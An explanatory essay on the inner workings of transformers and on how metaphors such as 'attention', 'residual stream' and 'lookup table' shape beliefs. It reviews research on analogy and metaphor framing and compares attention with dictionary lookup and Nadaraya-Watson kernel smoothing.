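# How metaphors for the inside of a transformer shape what researchers and the public believe about AI

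## What happens inside a transformer, and what does a metaphor add?

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers using a very large set of adjustable settings. Most of today's language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant.

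Most people use metaphors to describe a transformer. Engineers talk about attention, memory and neurons, and journalists write about thinking machines or glorified autocomplete. These metaphors compare a computation to something familiar, and people who hear them form expectations about what the machine can do and whether it has aims of its own. Some of these expectations are right, but telling which ones requires a plain account of the computation, and then some idea of how metaphors work.

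### From a sentence to a probability

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. Their network had an encoder that processed the original sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Most language models keep only a version of the decoder. The sizes below are from the smaller of the paper's two main models. Current models are far bigger, but the basic steps are the same.

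A good next word for the unfinished sentence "The dogs in the yard" is "are" or "were". "Is" would be a mistake, even though the nearest noun, "yard", is singular.

Ordinary software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Vaswani and colleagues' English-German model had about 37,000 tokens. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 512 numbers set during training. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds to each vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

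The five vectors then enter an attention layer. The layer multiplies each of them by three grids of numbers, or matrices, and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It combines them like this:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The small T means that K's rows become columns, so that multiplying Q by the result gives one score for every pair of tokens. Each score is a dot product, found by multiplying a query and a key number by number and adding up the results. The score is high when the two vectors are large and point in similar directions.

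Here d is the length of a query or key, which was 64 in the 2017 model. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax function into a region where training has almost no effect. Dividing by the square root of d counteracts this. Softmax then turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying by V uses those weights to average the values, so each token gets its own blend of information from the others.

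In the example, the row for "yard" matters most because the model will predict the next word from it. If training has produced suitable matrices, the query from "yard" gets a high score with the key from "dogs", and the value from "dogs" adds to that row the information that the subject is plural. The design specifies only the multiplications and has no rules about subjects or plurals, so any link between the two words comes from the numbers set in training.

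The decoder sets each token's scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so "dogs" receives nothing from "yard". The layer runs eight of these operations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. A single head has to blend everything into one average, so Vaswani and colleagues used several so that different heads could pick up different kinds of information.

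The model adds the output of attention to a token's vector instead of replacing the vector. Engineers call this running total the residual stream, and every later layer adds to it in the same way.

Next comes the feed-forward layer, which computes

$$\max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Here x is the vector of one token. The layer expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 numbers is a unit, or artificial neuron. The layer applies the same operation to each token separately, so no information passes between "dogs" and "yard" at this step.

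The 2017 decoder repeated this pattern six times. The model then converts the final vector for "yard" into one score for each token on the list, and a last softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the computation has worked well, "are" gets a much higher probability than "is". The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

### Weights, activations and the product around them

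Weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every user and every sentence. Activations are numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they change with each input. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values consist of what the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) calls "learnable weights", while the queries, keys and values themselves are activations.

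The field's vocabulary makes weights and activations harder to tell apart. "Attention weights", the shares that softmax produces, are activations, since the model computes them afresh for each sentence. "Memory" can refer to either. A model can complete "The capital of France is" because of its weights, but it can repeat a name from two paragraphs earlier only because that name is in the current input and affects the activations. "Learning" can mean that training has changed the weights, or that a model has picked up a pattern from a few examples in its input without any change to the weights. A claim about what a model remembers or learns can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

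The trained model also differs from the product that people use. A transformer outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and other software chooses a token from the list, often with some randomness. This software may also put the company's instructions in front of the user's text, run web searches, block certain answers or save notes from earlier conversations. If a chatbot greets someone by name after a week, a program probably stored the name and pasted it into the new input. "It remembers me" is then a fair description of the product, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

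### How people read a metaphor

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. *Metaphors as models* (Humar, 2021) illustrates this with Aristotle's example of Achilles as a lion, in which Achilles is the target and the lion is the source. Listeners infer that Achilles is brave, but not that he walks on four legs.

Even the plain account above relies on metaphors, including "heads", "keys", "streams" and "training". The design handbook *Grasping AI* (2023) points out that "training" a model feels very different from "fitting" it to data, although both terms can describe the same adjustment of numbers. "Fitting" suggests drawing a line through points on a graph, while "training" suggests teaching a pupil or a dog, which might go on to do something its trainer never showed it.

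Calling someone a lion attributes the lion's bravery to them, but not its four legs. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner rejected the idea that an analogy works better the more features its two sides share. An electric battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. Both are often cylindrical, but this doesn't strengthen the analogy, and a difference in shape wouldn't weaken it.

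Gentner distinguished attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). People who hear that an atom is like the solar system keep relations and drop the attributes, so they conclude that electrons revolve around a nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. Many metaphors, perhaps most, also work this way. Others rest on a single striking attribute, as when someone calls a tall woman a giraffe.

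The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass when they compare an atom to the solar system. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over connected systems of relations, a preference she called systematicity. Mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. The same dependencies hold in the analogy's model of the atom, with electrical attraction in place of gravity. Temperature has no role in that system, so people leave it out.

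Gentner's theory describes which conclusions people draw from an analogy, not whether those conclusions are true. She treated their plausibility as a separate matter. In her own example, "revolves around" is among the relations that people transfer most readily from the solar system to the atom, but in quantum mechanics electrons do not follow orbits.

In a later encyclopedia article, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner describes how the extra conclusions arise. Once people have lined up the shared relations, they project whatever else belongs to the same system in the source onto the target. She calls the results candidate inferences. These can be wrong, so people need to check that they fit the mapping, don't contradict what is already known about the target and, if the analogy has a purpose, are relevant to it. According to an earlier report, *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (1980),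 comparing light to water waves was helpful, but comparing chemical processes to life processes such as putrefaction was misleading.

The word "attention" illustrates the difference between a mapped relation and a candidate inference. When a person attends more to one thing, they have less attention left for others. Softmax shares this relation because its weights must sum to one. Human attention also belongs to someone, who usually has a reason for attending. Because this is part of how we understand human attention, we can easily infer that it applies to a transformer too, but nothing in the formula corresponds to it.

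Another difficulty is that two people can accept the same metaphor and disagree about what follows from it. Boyd (1993) explains in *Metaphor and theory change* that the philosopher Max Black thought a metaphor applies a whole set of commonplaces about the source to the target, rather than stating a definite list of similarities, which makes it more open-ended than a comparison.

### Teaching a theory and building one

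The philosopher Richard Boyd distinguished two kinds of metaphor in science. Scientists use some metaphors to teach what they already know and could state without metaphor. They use others, which Boyd called theory-constitutive, to help build a theory that does not exist yet. As Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) summarise his view, these metaphors express claims that nobody can yet state literally. In *Productive perils*, Rodríguez (2018) gives the example of the computational theory of mind, which treats the mind as a kind of computer. Most talk about AI does the reverse and describes computers in terms taken from the mind.

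Darwin's "natural selection" shows that a theory-building metaphor can help explain an idea but also mislead readers. Bond (2004) recounts in *Patterns in Nature* how Darwin modelled the idea on breeders, who pick the animals with the traits they want. The comparison helped him explain how small variations could add up over generations. It also suggested that someone was doing the selecting, and critics used Darwin's wording to argue for an active God. By the third edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin insisted that he used such expressions only for brevity.

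A theory-building metaphor can also turn out to describe nothing. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, adapts Boyd's idea to argue that the metaphor behind a new scientific term limits what the term could refer to. If researchers later find something roughly like what the metaphor implies, the term refers to that thing, even if they were wrong about many details; otherwise, the term is empty. One of Cummiskey's examples of an empty term is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Oxygen caused the observations that led chemists to the word, but it doesn't fit what they were describing.

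Explaining transformers requires both kinds of metaphor. The architecture has a complete literal description, with the formulas above at its core, so a metaphor for the attention operation is a teaching aid that a reader no longer needs after understanding the formula. But researchers can print out every trained weight in a large model and still lack a full account of why it gave one answer and not another, so they use metaphors to frame hypotheses about what the weights do.

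The same word is often used in both ways. A student may learn "attention" as the name of a weighted average and later, without noticing the change, use it as a theory of what the model finds important. Rodríguez warns of metaphors "becoming the theory" and doubts that anyone can cleanly separate scientific uses from educational ones. Boyd's distinction therefore applies better to particular uses of a word than to the word itself.

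### Three questions for any metaphor

We can evaluate a metaphor by checking the inferences people draw from it. This is more useful than calling the metaphor itself true or false, because nobody who uses one means that the source and the target are the same thing. To check the inferences, we can ask what the metaphor maps onto what, what it predicts correctly about the transformer, and what it predicts wrongly.

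The formulas are enough to check some predictions, such as that attention weights sum to one. Testing predictions about what a trained model does with its weights requires experiments. Differences in attributes matter little in either case, as with the shape of a battery.

The term "residual stream" is a convenient test case. The river is the vector that the layers update for one token, and the tributaries are the outputs that the layers add to it. "Downstream" means later in the stack of layers.

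Much of what this metaphor implies is correct. An early layer's contribution can still be there many layers later, without every layer in between having to copy it. If an engineer removes one layer, the other layers' contributions still flow through the channel, although later layers may compute something different.

Other predictions fail. Tributaries only add water, but a layer can add negative numbers that cancel an earlier layer's contribution. Water from two tributaries can't be separated once it mixes, whereas a vector of 512 numbers can hold several contributions in different directions, and later layers can pick them out separately. Rivers also flow in only one direction, but during training the signal that corrects the weights travels backwards through the same additions. This is a large part of why the additions are there. According to *Machine Learning*, they stop that signal from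 fading away, as special gates did in older networks.

Each of the five tokens has its own stream. The streams run through the layers side by side, and only attention carries information from one to another. The word "stream" might also lead a newcomer to picture a single river running along the sentence, from "The" to "yard". How much each of these errors matters depends on what the metaphor is for. Someone who wants to delete information from a model needs to know that layers can subtract. For a beginner, the single river is the worse mistake, because it suggests that the model works through the sentence one word at a time, when it can process all five tokens at once.

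## How much do metaphors change beliefs about science in general?

Gentner's theory describes how people could reason from a metaphor, but people might also use metaphorical words without reasoning from them. For example, someone who talks about an electric "current" may never think of water.

Psychologists have looked for three effects. A metaphor might change how people solve a problem, because they reason about the thing described as if it worked like the thing it is compared to. It might change their attitudes, meaning what they are for or against. Or it might make a message more persuasive than a literal message arguing for the same thing. Persuasion doesn't have to involve reasoning from the comparison. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) reviews six explanations for why metaphors might persuade, and two of them are that people enjoy metaphors and that speakers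 who use them seem more credible.

### Electricity as water or as a crowd

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, studied how people solve simple electric circuit problems, which have right answers. Nobody can see what happens inside a wire, so people often rely on a metaphor.

In these circuits, a battery drives current and a resistor limits it. Two batteries in series, one after the other, produce more current than one, and two resistors in series let less through. Beginners can usually guess this, but parallel circuits, with the parts side by side, are harder. Two batteries in parallel produce the same current as one, and two resistors in parallel let more through.

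Picturing water should help people reason about batteries. A battery is like a reservoir, where the pressure depends on the height of the water. Stacking two reservoirs doubles the height and so the pressure. Putting them side by side leaves the pressure unchanged, though the water lasts longer. Water is less helpful for resistors, because people think of them as narrow pipes and assume that two obstacles must be worse than one, even side by side. A crowd passing through gates is easier to picture, since two gates side by side let more people through than one. But a crowd has no obvious equivalent of a battery.

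In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students solved four circuit problems and then said how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed only the students who had pictured it the same way throughout. They also excluded students who pictured water but couldn't answer questions about reservoirs. This left seven students who pictured water and eight who pictured moving objects.

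As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the opposite. Gentner and Gentner reported this pattern as statistically significant, with F(1,13) = 4.53 and p < 0.05, but that F value gives a p of about 0.053. Chance alone would therefore produce a pattern this strong about 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

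In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the metaphors to eighteen beginners, who read a one-page explanation comparing electricity to a crowd of mice, water driven by a pump, or water from a reservoir. The table gives the share of correct answers, except that the first row also counts "equal to" as correct.

| Question | Mice (7 people) | Pump (6) | Reservoir (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current with two parallel resistors, compared with one | 93% | 58% | 70% |
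| Voltage with two parallel batteries, compared with one | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Flow of mice or water in the equivalent arrangements | 32% | 42% | 35% |

As predicted, the mice group did better on resistors, scoring 93% against 63% for the two water groups together. The reservoir group was predicted to do best on batteries, but it did no better than the others, and on a second version of the task the mice group clearly beat both water groups.

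The last row of the table suggests why. Most people in the reservoir group didn't understand how reservoirs combine, so they had no correct idea to carry over to batteries. In later interviews, people also mistakenly thought that water flows more weakly the further it gets from its source, and that current fades in the same way as it goes around a circuit.

The effect is clearer in one interview than in the group scores. A person who was picturing electricity as water predicted that two parallel resistors would reduce the current. The experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, and the same person, with no new knowledge of electricity, soon worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

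### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and reasoning are about crime. Participants say how they would solve a problem that has no correct answer, so the experiments measure something between problem solving and attitudes.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, while most of the students pointed to the statistics.

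The difference corresponds to a Cohen's w of about 0.18, an effect size between the conventional thresholds for small (0.1) and medium (0.3).

The effect also appeared when the two reports differed by a single word. Among 253 people recruited online, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". In another experiment, 178 people chose one aspect of the city to investigate, and 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. These gaps were about twice as large as the gap between Republicans and everyone else in the same studies.

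The words "beast" and "virus" alone weren't enough to change what people proposed. People who gave a synonym for "beast" and then read a report without the metaphor proposed enforcement as often as those who gave a synonym for "virus". The metaphor also had no detectable effect when it came in the report's last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows, such as a remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened".

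Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in a second set of experiments, when people chose from a list of solutions (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013). Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed this up with four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants after exclusions (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). They added a version that called crime "a problem", and versions without the other metaphors in the report.

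Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. In the largest, they scored people's top two choices from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime at all changed opinions much more than the choice of word did. In the American experiment that measured opinions before and after reading, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word people had read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but they planned the fourth to be large enough.

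Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They blamed the way both teams had classified one of the five options, "neighborhood watch programs". On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated this option 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform. When they combined 350 people from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with 526 new participants, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement.

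This evidence is weak. A simple comparison of those two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a significant result from a model that also included people's sex, age and politics. With the old classification, their model of the same data showed the reverse effect, with "virus" making people favour enforcement. The two groups did choose differently across the five options (w = 0.14), mainly because 32% of the virus group picked neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of the beast group. Whether that difference supports the original claim depends on how one classifies neighbourhood watch, which is ambiguous.

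A new experiment in the same paper avoided this problem by offering 521 people only two options, street patrols or education. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group (w = 0.09, p = 0.039). This is the cleanest evidence in the dispute, and it suggests the effect is real but about half as large as the 2011 experiments indicated.

The two teams also disagreed about what to compare a metaphor with. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" isn't a neutral word, and people did rate it as describing much less severe crime than "beast" or "virus". The objection is fair, but an experiment without some baseline can show only that two metaphors lead to different answers, not whether either one changed what people would otherwise have thought. A comparison of reactions to "autocomplete" and "thinking machine" has the same limitation.

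### Cancer as an enemy

*Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) describes George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that people think about abstract subjects through metaphors. On this view, calling cancer an enemy in a war guides people's behaviour as well as their opinions.

Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *The War on Prevention*, found that describing cancer as an enemy weakened some of people's intentions to protect themselves from it. This is likely because people fight an enemy by attacking it, whereas preventing cancer often means limiting oneself, for instance by eating less red meat. If that is right, the metaphor did harm because people reasoned from it sensibly.

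The result concerns intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. It also complicates the crime studies, because people talk about fighting viruses too. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that this was one reason people in 2014 agreed less about which policies went with "virus" than about which went with "beast".

### Averages across many experiments

The meta-analysis *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) averaged the results of 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The studies were all about politics, though some concerned scientific topics such as climate change.

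The average effect was d = 0.11. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and values of about 0.2 or less count as small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means a random person who read the metaphor has about a 53% chance of scoring higher than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. Sopory and Dillard's earlier meta-analysis found a similar effect on attitudes, a correlation of 0.07, or a d of about 0.14. Differences this small are common when researchers compare two ways of wording a persuasive message.

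The average hides some large differences:

| Outcome or type of metaphor | Studies | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is | 23 | 0.29 |
| Attitudes, such as support for a policy | 79 | 0.10 |
| Intentions, such as whether to vote | 10 | not significant |
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 |

The last two rows distinguish metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A study of words might test a text that describes politics with terms like "battle" and "attack". A study of concepts might test a text that presents an election as a contest of strategies, even if it contains no obvious metaphor. Concepts have the larger effect, but some of it may have nothing to do with metaphor, because an article about campaign tactics also contains different information from an article about policies.

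Metaphorical words are closer to what the crime experiments tested. Their effect on attitudes was almost zero (d = 0.03), but their effect on beliefs was larger (d = 0.27). The estimate for beliefs comes from only 16 studies and has a wide plausible range, from 0.06 to 0.48. Still, the difference suggests that a metaphor can change what people think is true more easily than what they support.

Brugman and colleagues left out Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments, which had no version without a metaphor, but included the four by Steen and colleagues. They also found signs that journals prefer positive results. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations and other sources, though this difference could be due to chance. One standard correction for missing studies left the overall average unchanged.

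Of the three effects, persuasion has the strongest evidence, with tens of thousands of participants, but the effect is small. The effect on attitudes is even smaller when only the words differ. The effect on problem solving has the clearest explanation, because Gentner and Gentner predicted which mistakes each metaphor would cause. But they analysed data from only 33 people across two experiments, and one of their main predictions failed.

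### When metaphors matter more

A metaphor's effect seems to depend heavily on how well people understand the thing it draws on. The reservoir metaphor didn't help people who misunderstood reservoirs. Similarly, comparing attention to a database lookup won't teach much to someone who doesn't know how databases work.

Knowledge of the subject being described may weaken a metaphor's effect, because people who already have a view of the subject have less need for a metaphor. In Steen and colleagues' first two experiments, people's preferences before reading strongly predicted their preferences afterwards. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor, but only 49% of answers from Republicans did, about what chance would produce. Perhaps Republicans already had firmer views on crime. The evidence on political knowledge is mixed,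 however. Steen and colleagues cite some research in which framing works best on people who know little about politics, and other research in which people need some knowledge for it to work. Brugman and colleagues could not settle the question because too few studies had measured political knowledge.

Longer exposure might also make a difference, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. Most participants read a metaphor once, often in a single sentence. When a study repeated its message, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure. Gentner and Gentner suspected that their second experiment had weaker results partly because one page of teaching was too little to replace the ideas people already had. Everyday metaphors may also be stronger than those in the laboratory. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, found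 that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political language are typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

A metaphor may matter most when people have no other way to picture something. Steen and colleagues suggested that their participants could understand a report about crime without one. But a beginner predicting the current in a circuit has little else to rely on. None of these experiments tested this idea directly, and the electricity and crime studies differ in many other ways.

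If metaphors have more influence when people can't picture a subject and have few opinions about it, they should affect what people believe about the inside of a transformer more than whether they want governments to regulate AI. Few people can picture the computation without help, but many already have opinions about regulation. On average, metaphors affect beliefs more than attitudes, which fits this prediction. Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect on topics in science and education (d = 0.11) as on other topics (d = 0.23), which fits it less well.

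## Is attention a lookup in a table?

The words "query", "key" and "value" come from programming. Programmers often store information in a dictionary, or associative array, which is a table that holds each value under a key. A program submits a query, and the table returns the value whose key equals the query. If a dictionary stores directors under film titles, the query "Blade Runner" returns "Ridley Scott", but the misspelling "Blade Runer" returns nothing.

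Many explanations of attention still start from this picture. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, first describes a database that returns the value whose key equals the query, then replaces the single value with a weighted combination. The replacement matters because someone who remembers only the database will wrongly expect attention to have fixed entries and exact matches.

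### From film facts to vectors

Exact matching is hard to train. Training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the model's errors, which works only if small adjustments produce small changes in the output. With an exact lookup, a small change to the query usually returns the same entry, but occasionally switches the result to a different one.

Researchers worked around this by giving every entry some weight. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), a network produced a "key vector" and compared it with every slot in a memory, and a separate number controlled how much more weight the best matches received. This "key" was the search term, which in a transformer is called the "query".

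Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues built a network that answered questions about short stories (*End-To-End Memory Networks*, 2015). In one story, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the network has to say where the apple is. Each sentence had one vector for matching against the question and another for contributing to the answer. An earlier design had picked the single best match, but they used softmax to weight every sentence, which let them train the whole network from questions and answers alone. The network could also repeat the lookup after adding the first result to the question. On stories that required two facts, a second lookup cut the error rate from 62% to about 16%.

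*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) turned the two vectors into keys and values with different contents. Its network answered questions about films. When the facts came from a database, the network worked much like the dictionary of directors. A key combined the film and the relation, as in "Blade Runner, directed by", and the value was "Ridley Scott". When the facts came from Wikipedia articles, a key could be a whole stretch of text and its value just the name in the middle, because a question tends to resemble the words around its answer. With separate keys and values, the network answered 93.9% of questions correctly from the database and 76.2% from Wikipedia, compared with 78.5% and 69.9% for the older kind of memory network.

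Miller and colleagues chose what went into each key, but researchers gave up that choice when they moved keys and values inside language models. In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (February 2017), Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave a language model separate keys and values computed from its own earlier activations, and found that it mainly used the five most recent activations. A few months later, Vaswani and colleagues described attention as mapping "a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output". The arithmetic is close to that of Miller and colleagues' film network, but training alone determines what a key contains.

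### A worked example

Suppose a head has three entries with values 10, 20 and 30, and the query's scores with their keys are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each result by their total, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values:

$$0.67 \times 10 + 0.24 \times 20 + 0.09 \times 30 \approx 14.2$$

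If the first key is the right match, a table would return 10. The head returns 14.2, which no entry contains. The result depends heavily on the size of the scores:

| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 19.3 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 14.2 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 10.0005 |

If the scores were ten times smaller, the output would be close to 20, the average of the three values, and if they were ten times larger, it would be almost exactly what the table would return. Training can make a head's scores larger by increasing the numbers in its query and key matrices. So whether attention behaves like a lookup depends on the head and the text, and can't be determined from the formula alone.

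Even an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one entry doesn't work quite like a dictionary lookup. *Cubit* (2026) points out that as the scores grow, attention comes to resemble nearest-neighbour regression, which uses the closest entry whether or not it is an exact match. A head that had learned to match film titles might well treat "Blade Runer" as "Blade Runner".

A head also can't return an empty result, because its weights must sum to one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when no token matches, some heads in trained models put their weight on a default token, such as the first one in the text. That token's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

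### Heads that copy from earlier in the text

The lookup metaphor works best for what Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Quill, and "Ada" appears again 300 words later. An induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "Quill".

This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "Quill" also records that "Ada" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated vectors. The query from the second "Ada" scores highly with the key from "Quill" because that key contains information about "Ada". The value from "Quill" then makes "Quill" a more likely next token. In effect, the model looks up "Ada" in a dictionary built from the text and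 finds the entry "Quill".

Elhage and colleagues gave a small model a repeating sequence of random tokens to check that these induction heads were not relying on familiar word combinations. The heads still gave high weight to the right places. A table of which words usually follow which could not do this, since random sequences have no usual continuations.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models and switched off individual heads in more than 50,000 tests. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced how much earlier text helped them predict later tokens. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational: induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads might account for most of this ability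 in models of every size.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports scores for how strongly each attention head in Llama-3-8B, a model Meta released that year, picks out the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98, which the paper treats as a sign of specialisation. Since the other heads scored lower, a strong example of lookup is not necessarily typical of attention.

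Copying also can't explain everything a model does with examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) contrasts tasks whose answer is in the prompt with tasks such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". The right continuation is "Cairo", which the prompt doesn't contain. The examples show that the answer should be a capital, but the model has to get "Cairo" from its weights.

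### Where the table misleads

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero from ordinary scores, so every visible token contributes something to the output. People who picture a table may look for the one token that "the answer came from" when there isn't one. The blend can still be useful because values in a real transformer are vectors, and an average of two vectors that point in different directions keeps a scaled-down part of each.

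The metaphor is also wrong about matching. In a dictionary, a query matches a key if the two are equal. In "The dogs in the yard", the query from "yard" needs to match the key from "dogs", a different word with a different meaning. Equality is also symmetric, but attention doesn't have to be. *Transformers and Attention*, a set of teaching slides by the economist Jesse Perla, gives the example of a model that predicts companies' returns. The model might learn to give Apple a high weight when the query comes from a start-up, because large technology firms are informative about start-ups, but give the start-up a low weight when the query comes from Apple.

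Finally, a transformer computes its keys and values from the prompt, whereas the film dictionary exists before anyone asks about a film. Each layer computes new ones, and the same word can produce different keys in different sentences. While a model is writing, the surrounding software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens, so there is a real table in the computer's memory, but it covers only the text the model is working on. *Attention*, an online explainer from Oliver's Notes, says that every pair is saved instead of a running summary because each new query weights the pairs differently.

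A transformer does contain one ordinary lookup table, which it uses to turn each token into its first vector. *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the programming blog Made of Bugs, shows that the code for this step just selects a row by the token's number, without the queries or softmax used in attention.

Elhage and colleagues found that a very small transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, behaves much like a table of three-token patterns stored in its weights. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", for example, the table raises the probability of "mind". However, each head stores these patterns in two parts. One part determines how much weight "in" gives to "keep", and the other determines which next tokens "keep" makes more likely. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in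 bay" and "keep … at mind". A table with a separate entry for each phrase wouldn't have this problem. In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first, and Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a program running an algorithm.

### Attention as a weighted average from 1964

In his online notebook entry *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the operation is better described as kernel smoothing. He also objects to the word "attention".

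Suppose someone wants to estimate the price of a flat from past sales. They could find the most similar flat and use its price, but this ignores all the other sales. They could also average several similar flats, but a close match should count for more than a distant one. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed averaging all the known outcomes, with weights that depend on similarity:

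$$\frac{K(x_1, x_o)\,y_1 + K(x_2, x_o)\,y_2 + \dots + K(x_n, x_o)\,y_n}{K(x_1, x_o) + K(x_2, x_o) + \dots + K(x_n, x_o)}$$

Here x_o is the new flat, each x_i is a flat that has already sold, and y_i is its price. K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two flats are. Dividing by the sum of all the similarities makes the weights add up to one.

To get attention from this formula, Shalizi treats x_o as the query, the x_i as the keys and the y_i as the values. The kernel is e raised to the power of the attention score. In the worked example, the three similarities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the formula gives

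$$\frac{10 \times 7.39 + 20 \times 2.72 + 30 \times 1}{7.39 + 2.72 + 1} \approx 14.2$$

This is the same calculation as before. Several heads are several smoothers with different kernels, whose outputs the layer combines.

Shalizi worked this out independently and later learned that others had done so before him. He credits *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) with what seems to be the first published statement of the idea. Tsai and colleagues also used it to design experiments in which they changed the kernel or the values separately. They found, for example, that models did consistently better when information about a token's position affected the weights but not the values.

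Tsai and colleagues acknowledge using "kernel" loosely. Under a strict definition, the similarity of A to B must equal the similarity of B to A, and attention can break this rule, as in the start-up and Apple example. A symmetric version they tried performed about as well on translation and text prediction.

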